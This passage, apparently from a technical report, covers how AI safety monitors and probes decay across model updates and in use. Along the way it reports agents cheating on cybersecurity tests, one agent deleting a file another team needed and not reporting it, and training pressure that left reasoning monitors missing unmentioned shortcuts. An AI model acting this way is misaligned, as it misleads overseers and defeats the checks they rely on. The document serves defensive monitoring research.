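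Most known failures persisted. If the small and large networks' errors were unrelated, the small network would have been right on about 70% of the images that the large one got wrong. It was right on only 19% of them, so a map of the small network's failures would still cover 81% of the large network's.

Starting both versions from the same weights is closer to how developers usually update language models, but it did not prevent flips. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from one pretrained network, and 19% of the second network's errors were new. A group of networks tended to be uncertain about the flipped images, but it was just as uncertain about many others, so developers can't use uncertainty to pick out the flips in advance.

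Developers can reduce flips by adding a penalty during training. For each training image *i*, the penalty is

(*α* + *β* × *cᵢ*) × *dᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* measures how far the new network's output is from the old one's, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the old network got the image right and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, a departure from the old output costs six times as much on an image that the old network got right. Yan and colleagues found that this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% when they retrained the same design. For the larger network, it cut them from 4.9% to 2.9%, but the error rate rose from 25.9% to 26.5%. The old map would then cover 89% of the new network's failures instead of 81%, at the cost of about a sixth of the improvement in accuracy. Averaging 16 networks in each version worked even better, with 1.6% negative flips, but it multiplies the cost of running the system by 16.

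Researchers are still working on such methods, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). An update can also weaken a model's resistance to attack, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls a *robustness negative flip*. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal these flips, because the new model may still handle the input correctly until an attacker alters it.

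### Language models across versions

Reports on new language models usually give only total failure rates, which do not show how many earlier failures persist. Failure First's *New Models, Same Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from a small red-teaming project, reports that the same attacks succeeded 60% of the time against both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, two versions of Google's open model. The attacks that worked on Gemma 3 could all have worked on Gemma 4, or as few as a third of them could have. With 100 attacks, 60 would succeed against each model, and at least 20 would have to succeed against both.

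Failure First initially concluded that Gemma 4 was no safer than Gemma 3. After testing ten types of attack, it revised that conclusion, finding Gemma 4 more resistant only to attacks that escalate a request in structured steps. If so, a monitor built from Gemma 3's failures would contain many obsolete examples of that type but remain relevant for the others. The extended test used only 342 records, or about 34 per type, so the result for any one type is uncertain.

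The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheat on cybersecurity tests by leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article on the results, gives the counts for three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. Chance could easily explain these differences. The problem clearly persisted across versions, but the totals do not show whether the models cheated on the same tasks or in the same ways.

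Much larger differences appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

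This comparison is not a controlled test of one update, because the two models may differ in size, training data and intended use as well as generation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

The averages also don't show which scenarios a monitor for Neon would have to cover. Neon could reach 8.0% by cheating in every run of two scenarios, in which case the monitor could concentrate on those two, or by cheating in 8% of the runs of each scenario, in which case it would have to cover all 25. To measure the effect of an update, testers would have to run a model on the same scenarios before and after the update, with the same tools and instructions, and publish the results for each scenario.

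Failures can move even without retraining. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked individually. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more with an instruction against it. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure, so a monitor that had learned to look for web searches would have caught a smaller share of it.

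### Training against the signal that a monitor reads

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of cheating. Developers may be tempted to penalise those signs during training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test. A shortcut always passes, while honest work passes 40% of the time. Developers subtract 0.5 points whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The average rewards are then:

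- 0.4 for honest work
- 0.5 for a shortcut that the reasoning mentions
- 1.0 for a shortcut that the reasoning does not mention

Training favours whatever gets the most reward, so this penalty pushes the model towards silent shortcuts. Raising the penalty to 0.9 would give honest work more reward than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut would still get the most.

Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing a small existing run in which training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to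 36.4%.

Someone who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. A monitor that uses only the reasoning cannot catch a shortcut the model never mentions, so its best possible recall dropped from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and about 46 of them would have been silent, compared with 11 before. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This is compatible with the 61% drop because that figure counts terms rather than shortcuts, and the model may have mentioned each shortcut more briefly.

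In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the process that assigned rewards, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, though it comes from one pair of runs. It does not show that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, because training that rewards results can produce more of them on its own. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* similarly reports, anecdotally, that agents discovered more complex and less detectable hacks as the company scaled up reinforcement learning.

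Developers could weaken a monitor of a model's reasoning without noticing, even if they train only against a separate monitor of its outputs. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that, in small artificial tasks, models penalised only for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task.

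To notice when retraining has hidden a failure, developers need evidence of shortcuts that does not depend on what the model writes, such as a record of its actions or a check of the finished work. Google could measure shortcuts that the model did not mention because it also examined the solutions. AISI found that neither asking models whether they had cheated nor analysing their reasoning identified every case of cheating.

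### Repairing failures or saving them for tests

Developers can use each failure that testers find to repair the model, train the monitor or test the monitor. Once they have trained the model or monitor on a failure, its success on that failure no longer shows how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

The argument for repair is that it prevents harm directly. If the model no longer produces a failure, no alarm or fallback is needed for it, and it doesn't matter whether the monitor would have caught it. Leaving a dangerous failure in a released model just to preserve a test would be hard to defend. Repair based on known failures can also be very effective, as it was for Gupta and colleagues' indoor robot.

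Retraining makes the monitor's old test results less reliable, even when it causes no negative flips. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 failures, and retraining then fixes 50 of the most obvious ones, all of which the monitor caught. The monitor now catches 40 of the remaining 50, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 80%. Developers can detect this drop only if they have failures that were not used to retrain the model or train the monitor.

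Several organisations already save findings for this purpose. AISI tested its automated cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists private held-out evaluations as a defence against tampering with training or test data, and safety regression tests as a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

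Saved failures become less useful with each update, because recall is measured only on inputs that the current model fails. If half of 100 saved failures persist, only 50 are left for measuring recall. The old model failed on all 50 too, so they provide no information about negative flips, the inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one fails. Saved examples stay useful for a guard trained to recognise harmful requests if its labels depend on the request alone, since a request for a nerve agent remains harmful whether or not the new model would answer it.

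Splitting the findings between training and testing is usually the best choice, but small test sets provide weak evidence. Suppose testers have found 30 unrelated families of failures, and the monitor always catches either all or none of a family. If the monitor catches all 30 without having trained on any of them, its miss rate on new families is below about 10% with 95% confidence. If developers train it on 15 families and it catches the other 15, the bound is 18%.

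Developers can replace some of the training data they give up with examples generated by a language model. Peng and colleagues needed only one real attack per strategy because they generated the rest. Generated variants are much less useful as test data, because they share patterns typical of the model that wrote them and all derive from the same few attacks. Real findings are therefore relatively more valuable in the test set.

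Developers can also use a finding for both purposes if they do so in the right order:

1. Run the current monitor on each new finding before anyone trains on it, and record whether it raises an alarm.
2. Release dangerous findings for repair and monitor training straight away.
3. Keep some less dangerous families out of all training, including the generation of variants.
4. After an update, rerun the saved families, the old failures and a sample of the inputs that the old model passed. Then search for failures of the new model.
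5. Replace saved families once developers have used them to choose between monitors or thresholds, because the final choice will partly fit those families.

Testing the monitor before training takes almost no effort and gives a trustworthy result even for the most dangerous findings, but that result applies only to the old model and the old monitor. The failure families saved for later can be used to test the updated model and monitor, but because these families are less dangerous, recall on them may differ from recall on the most dangerous failures.

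## Probes and thresholds after a model update

An update can ruin a monitor even if the model still fails on exactly the same inputs. Activation probes are especially vulnerable because their input is the model's activations, which the update can change.

### Why a probe belongs to one model

A text classifier reads a prompt as words, so the prompt's score stays the same when developers replace the chatbot behind the classifier. The classifier's recall can still fall because of negative flips, which are prompts that the old chatbot handled correctly but the new one does not.

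A probe instead receives *h(x)*, the list of numbers that the guarded model computes at one layer while it processes input *x*. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

*s(x)* = *w* · *h(x)* + *b*.

The weights *w* suit only the model whose activations they were trained on. Another model may represent harmfulness just as clearly, but in different places on the list. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and equally long lists.

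Developers accept this dependence because probes take almost no computation to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. A probe can also use internal states from before the model has written anything, which a text classifier never receives.

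A fine-tuned model starts from the old weights, so an old probe usually keeps much of its accuracy. Suppose a layer has just two activations. Harmless prompts centre on (0, 0), harmful ones centre on (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first number, so it separates the two groups by 2. An update could do two different kinds of damage:

- If it rotates all activations by 30 degrees, the harmful prompts centre on (1.73, 1). The groups are as far apart as before, but the probe separates them by only 1.73, so it ranks prompts less accurately.
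- If it adds 1 to the first activation of every prompt, the probe still separates the groups by 2 and ranks prompts as well as before. But every score has risen by 1, so more harmless prompts reach the threshold.

Two studies from 2026 measured this damage. Duan tested whether old probes still ranked prompts correctly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim) tested whether an old threshold still gave the intended false-positive rate.

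### How often updates spoil the ranking

Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four tasks. The harmfulness probes detect harmful requests, and the privacy probes detect text that contains personal information. The refusal probes distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar, such as a question about killing a Python process. The high-stakes probes distinguish serious situations from trivial ones in artificial examples. For each task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, each on a different random subset of the training data.

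Duan then left the probes unchanged and applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The others used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and trains only a small correction to add to them. Duan trained three corrections per model, for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal information, and tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The twelfth update, QLoRA, trained a safety correction on top of a quantised model. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, leaving 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and probe, which Duan calls cells.

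| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quantisation (8-bit and 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
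| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all quantisation methods, 1.9% of cells lost 0.05 or more. Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is not. The separate and merged corrections damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how an operator runs the model.

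The large number of cells makes these percentages look more precise than they are. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained corrections, four per model. Duan repeated the safety training with three random seeds and got similar results each time, but other training data or other models could give quite different rates.

The tasks also differed. The last column of this table gives the median loss of recall if the developer keeps the false-positive rate at 1%, which generally requires a new threshold.

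| Task | Median AUROC before | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 | Loss of recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 6.7 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 10.0 |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 11.7 |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | 3.3 |

Privacy probes were the most fragile. Duan suggests that a narrow feature, like the presence of a phone number, is easier to displace than a broad one like harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model directly on text with personal information. So many privacy probes ended below 0.70 partly because they were weaker before the updates.

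A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in recall. The median harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by only 0.024, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 points.

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the experiment on two Qwen models, using the same collection of prompts as Duan's refusal probes. Quantisation lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by less than 0.005 on the larger model and by 0.02 to 0.04 on the smaller one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of refusals lowered it by 0.05 to 0.10. These results confirm the contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning, but not Duan's ordering of the tasks, in which refusal probes were the most stable. A developer therefore cannot assume that a task's probes will stay accurate after an update because they were the most stable in Duan's experiment.

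### The signal usually moves and survives

A probe can fail because the updated model no longer represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, or because it represents the difference in another direction. Training a new probe on the updated model shows which has happened. In 42 cells that Duan tested, the new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if an update lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe with this recovery would reach 0.948.

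Other work agrees. Shire and Kim also retrained their probes after updates, and the median change in AUROC was close to zero. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that new probes for truth made fewer errors on the fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3, an open model, than on its base version. (A *base model* has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant.)

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calculated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one for four base models and measured how far it turned in their successors. It turned by 17 to 34 degrees in the developer's own chat model and by 31 to 35 degrees in a reasoning model trained on another model's answers. Yet the AUROC of the base model's probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 when applied to these successors.

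If both groups of scores are normal with equal spread, turning the direction by an angle *θ* would multiply the separation between them by cos *θ*. A turn of 30 degrees would leave 87% of the separation and lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation that new probes achieved, which was more than expected from the angle in every case. Part of the rotation may have been movement perpendicular to the old probes' weights, which does not affect a linear probe's scores. Developers therefore learn little from the angle alone and have to test the probe.

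### Predicting and repairing a loss of ranking

A developer with many probes may not have time to test all of them after every update. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before the updated model is tested. The predictor's inputs include the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes are in the original activations.

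Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables that predict the average loss of similar past cases. When Duan withheld a whole family of updates from training, the predictor's ranking of losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table. When Duan withheld one of the two language models, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so the advantage nearly disappeared. A developer who can retest only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with the predictor than with a simpler selection method. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first, but warns against using it to skip testing.

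Once a probe has gone stale, *label-free realignment* can often repair it:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, and record both activations for each prompt.
2. Fit a matrix *A* that turns each new activation into something close to the old one.
3. In use, multiply every new activation by *A* and give the result to the old probe.

Realignment needs no labels because the old model's activations supply the targets. Duan tried it on 216 cells. 105 had not lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. That is a fairly low bar, but typical results were much better. Privacy probes had an AUROC of 0.855 before the update, lost 0.13 to 0.15 without repair, and reached 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment. When Duan deliberately mismatched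 the pairs of activations, the probes got much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

Later evidence on realignment is less favourable. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 submission, *Fighting the Drift*, that followed probes through several stages of training in two other models. Realignment again closed much of the gap, but the realigned probe sometimes performed worse than a retrained one, and sometimes worse than the original probe left unchanged.

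Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes more durable from the start. They chose a fixed set of prompts as *anchors* and described every new prompt by the angles between its activations and the anchors' activations. The probe used these angles instead of the raw activations. For the best version, which combined several layers, fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.1 to 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 to 9.8 points for ordinary probes.

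Combining layers seems to matter more than the fact that rotating all the activations together leaves the angles between them unchanged. The method can benefit from that fact only if the anchors are recomputed with the updated model, and recomputing them did not reliably help. The version that used only one layer at a time was also no better than ordinary probes on the larger model.

### How a threshold fails while AUROC stays the same

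Suppose that a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To flag 1% of these prompts, the developer sets the threshold *T* to 2.326. An update then raises every score by 1. A harmless prompt now sets off an alarm if its old score was at least 1.326, so the false-positive rate becomes

P(*Z* ≥ 2.326 − 1) = P(*Z* ≥ 1.326) ≈ 9.2%,

where *Z* is a standard normal variable.

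Adding 1 to every score does not change which of two prompts scores higher, so AUROC stays the same. Suppose harmful prompts have a mean score of 2 and the same spread. The table shows what happens when all scores move up or down by 1 and the threshold stays at 2.326.

| | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
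| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |

Shire and Kim say that a guard *fails closed* if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and *fails open* if the rate falls to half or less. A guard that fails closed blocks too many harmless requests but usually also catches more harmful ones. A guard that fails open is more dangerous, although its users may notice only that it blocks fewer harmless requests.

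A change in spread has a similar effect. If an update multiplies every score by 1.25, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.1%, and AUROC again stays the same.

Such shifts arise because an update moves activations in some overall direction. If it adds a vector *d* to every activation, every score changes by *w* · *d*. Even a shift almost perpendicular to the probe's weights can matter if it is long enough. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. Safety training moved activations about 2.1 units towards "harmful" along the probe's direction (the shift's length times the cosine of its angle to that direction), while general training moved them almost none. At the old threshold, recall rose by 27 points after safety training and 4 after general training. With longer training, the damage never exceeded its level at 25 steps.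 Each kind of training was run only once, so these figures could vary considerably.

Using a probe as a training signal can also cause such a shift. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, training against a fixed probe moved the models' activations across its decision boundary, but the models mostly went on producing harmful answers. A retrained linear probe could still have detected the harmfulness.

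### What happened in sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured this problem on updates that model developers had released. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts from the older model and chose the layer with the best AUROC. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. They studied 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 results. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged over five versions of each probe and 1,000 ways of splitting the harmless prompts between setting the threshold and testing it.

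The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 results and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which require an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 or a final AUROC below 0.70. The table gives six examples, and its second column shows how many times higher the false-positive rate was after the update.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
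|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, second stage of chat training | × 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

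In the first example, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 figure is an average of many separate ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages. On a million harmless prompts, the guard would raise about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. At another layer of the same model, the probe flagged 48% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, up from 5%.

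The fifth example is the only one that failed open. The guard's recall halved, but its AUROC was still 0.973, which would look excellent in a report. Developers therefore cannot count on updates to make a guard stricter, though one case does not show how common this failure is.

Updates to a base model seem to be the most disruptive. The threshold failed in nine of the ten results where the older model was a base model, but in only two of the eight where the older model already had some chat training. The comparison is confounded by prompt format, because Shire and Kim mostly used plain text for the first group and each model's chat format for the second. They do not attribute the difference to the type of update.

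Two other works suggest that the difference is partly real. Shire and Kim summarise *The Base Case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026 that tested probes on several versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. There too, rankings survived while the threshold drifted, and the drift was smaller when the older model had already been through chat training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which does not concern safety, found that a probe's accuracy on OLMo-2 changed most in the first stage of chat training and then levelled off.

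Tsatsos's results show the same pattern, although Tsatsos used each probe's default threshold instead of one set for a target rate. On a separate set of prompts, the old probes' AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the reasoning models. But they flagged 38–68% of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts on those models, up from 29–42% on the base models. Tsatsos concludes that the probes can be reused, which is reasonable for ranking prompts, but reusing them requires a new threshold.

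A less strict threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. At a 5% target, the false-positive rate at least doubled in five of the 18 results and fell by more than half in one. In the five results that failed at the 1% target but not at 5%, the rate at the 1% target had only a little more than doubled or tripled.

### Checking and resetting the threshold without new labels

Most developers keep the harmless prompts that they used to set a threshold. After an update, they can run these prompts through the new model and estimate the new false-positive rate from the scores. If the scores have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* and are roughly normal, the estimated rate is

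P(*Z* ≥ (*T* − *μ*)/*σ*).

Shire and Kim compare this estimate with the old model's and raise a warning if it has at least doubled or halved. In the earlier example, the mean rises from 0 to 1, so the estimate rises from 1% to 9.2% and triggers a warning.

The test of this check covered 156 combinations of update and layer from the group that began with base models. A combination counted as damaged if its false-positive rate, measured on harmless prompts that the check had not used, had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. The table compares the check with three others.

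| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule, using Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed almost all the damage, because these updates hardly changed the ranking. The general test caught the most damage but also gave a warning in nearly half the harmless cases, since scores can change without affecting the share above the threshold. Counting alarms worked about as well as the formula. Neither is exact, partly because a false-positive rate of 1% produces only about ten alarms in 1,000 prompts, and chance alone typically changes that count by about three.

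Shire and Kim also tested whether the mean and standard deviation of the scores are enough to explain how an update changes the rate. Before scoring the second group of updates, they predicted that estimates based only on these two numbers would usually fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true change. The estimates did so in 90.5% of 63 cases. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed substantially, they did so 77% of the time, compared with 41% for estimates based only on the shift in the mean. An update therefore often changes the spread of the scores as well as their average.

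If the rate has changed, the developer can choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts on the updated model. This brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases that Shire and Kim tested. Choosing the threshold takes one pass through 1,000 prompts, and the probe stays the same.

Resetting the threshold also removes the extra recall that came with the false alarms. For the Mistral update in the first row of the earlier table, recall was 40% before the update, then 79% after it with the old threshold and 35% with the new one. The drop from 40% to 35% shows that the probe became slightly worse at ranking examples near the threshold, which the high recall at the old threshold had hidden. In most of the other results, recall after the reset was close to its original level or higher.

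The stored prompts must resemble the harmless prompts that the guard receives in use. *The Base Case* reports that resetting the threshold on harmless prompts from another source left the rate off target. Live traffic is a poor substitute because it contains some harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tested one method in which the developer keeps the share of live traffic above the threshold the same before and after the update. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic in the meantime, they make up most of the prompts above the threshold, and recall falls to between 21% and 32%.

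Measuring the updated guard's recall still requires labelled failures, and whoever controls the update or the reference data can defeat checks that use none.

### Why realignment can leave the false-positive rate wrong

Realignment is meant to make the new activations resemble the old ones, so it might also repair the threshold. Duan judged the repairs by AUROC, which cannot show whether the old threshold still works. Duan also does not specify how to fit the matrix *A*, so Shire and Kim tried two common methods. *Ridge regression* minimizes the average error while keeping the matrix's entries small. A *Procrustes* map can only rotate or reflect the activations.

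They applied both repairs, ridge regression and a Procrustes map, to nine results from each of three groups: the updates that began with base models, the later updates, and their own fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, it did so in 13. AUROC met Duan's criteria every time, but it had also met them before the repair.

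One likely reason is that a regression is fitted to minimize average error, while the false-positive rate depends on the highest 1% of scores. When a regression cannot predict its targets perfectly, its predictions vary less than the targets do. Suppose the realigned scores of harmless prompts have the right mean but only 90% of the original spread. The threshold, originally 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, is then 2.326/0.9 = 2.58 standard deviations above it, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the scores of harmful prompts shrink in the same way, AUROC stays the same. Procrustes maps do not shrink the activations, which fits their better performance, but Shire and Kim's direct tests of this explanation gave mixed results.

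Before a probe scores an activation, developers usually subtract the average activation of the training prompts and divide by the standard deviation. Another repair is to recompute these two figures on the updated model, but this can go wrong because of the mix of prompts. Shire and Kim found that with the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, this repair brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. With live traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was about 5 to 24 times its target, usually worse than with no repair.

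In the earlier example, harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 2, so a balanced set averages 1. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so its average is close to 0. Subtracting the live average instead of the balanced one therefore makes every score about 1 higher, which raises the false-positive rate to about 9% even if the update changed nothing.

A developer who realigns a probe or recomputes its averages should therefore set the threshold afterwards, using the repaired scores of harmless prompts.

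### Reconciling the two studies

Duan found that fine-tuning often makes probes stale, while Shire and Kim found no stale probe by Duan's criteria in 18 results from public updates. These findings are compatible because they concern different properties of a monitor. If a probe ranks examples less accurately after an update, its recall falls at any fixed false-positive rate, and no threshold can restore it. A shift in the scores changes both recall and the false-positive rate at the old threshold, but setting a new threshold corrects this. An update can cause either problem, both or neither.

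The AUROC losses differ in size between the studies, and not only because the updates differed. The median loss in Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037 and the 0.05 to 0.10 that Bakker and Louizos found. Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all varied.

The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer that worked best before the update, while the other two studies covered six fixed layers, some of them poor choices. At other layers in Shire and Kim's experiments, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. They also averaged activations over many prompt tokens, whereas Duan used only the last one, and an average may be less sensitive to small changes. If these explanations are right, a developer who chooses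 the layer carefully can avoid much of the loss in ranking performance that Duan measured. However, choosing the layer carefully did not keep the threshold valid in Shire and Kim's results.

These studies also tested only models much smaller than the commercial ones that companies already guard with probes, such as Google's Gemini. Shire and Kim's models have at most 9 billion parameters, Duan's have 2 and 7 billion, and the largest that Tsatsos tested has 32 billion. No comparable public measurements exist for the larger commercial models, but an operator can make the measurement privately, because running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through an updated model takes very little compute.

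## Detecting decay in use and deciding when to revalidate

When developers update a model, they know its monitor needs retesting. But users, attackers and the operating environment change without notice, so the operator has to detect the monitor's decay in the running system, where most cases are unlabeled.

Labels often arrive late. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that a diagnosis may come days, weeks or months after a prediction. A guard also removes evidence, because nobody sees what a blocked request would have led to. Harmful requests that the guard misses are left among the unflagged ones, so an operator who reviews only flagged cases can measure precision but not recall. If attackers switch to a technique the guard does not recognise, the only sign this operator might see is fewer alarms.

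### Auditing flagged and unflagged cases

Operators can recover the missing evidence by having people label random samples from both groups. For a blocked request, the developer can generate the answer without sending it to the user. The counts below are invented.

| | Cases | Audited | Harmful in the audit | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 40 | 800 |
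| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 |

The estimated recall is 800/998, or 80%, but it depends heavily on the single harmful case in the unflagged sample. Finding one in 5,000 is consistent with 5 to about 1,100 misses in total (95% confidence), so the recall could be anywhere from 42% to 99%. To show that it is at least 90%, the operator would have to establish that no more than 89 of the 990,000 unflagged cases are harmful. That would take an audit of about 33,000 unflagged cases that finds no harmful ones.

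Reviewers' mistakes also matter at these rates. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless case in 1,000 harmful, an audit of 5,000 unflagged cases will produce about five false finds for every real one. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first one calls harmful.

Operators can find more misses by concentrating the audit on unflagged cases that score just below the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 150 of the 198 misses. An audit of 2,000 of them would find about 30. An audit of 3,000 of the remaining 980,000 would probably find none, but that result would be consistent with up to about 980 misses. Auditing near the threshold gives a good estimate of the misses there but is unlikely to reveal a new technique that scores low, so some of the audit has to cover low scores.

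The sample also has to match the current population. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10% and audits 90 men and 10 women each month, the same proportions as among its patients. It finds 7 false alarms among the men and 2 among the women, a rate of 9%. If the hospital's patients later become 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but an audit that still samples 90 men and 10 women will still show 9%.

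### Sequential tests for a harmful rise in failures

An operator who repeats an ordinary statistical test as results come in will sooner or later get a false warning. With a 5% chance of error per test, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that operators can check after every new label. It works like this:

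1. Before release, measure the failure rate on labelled test cases and calculate an upper bound *U* on the true rate.
2. Choose the largest acceptable increase, *ε*.
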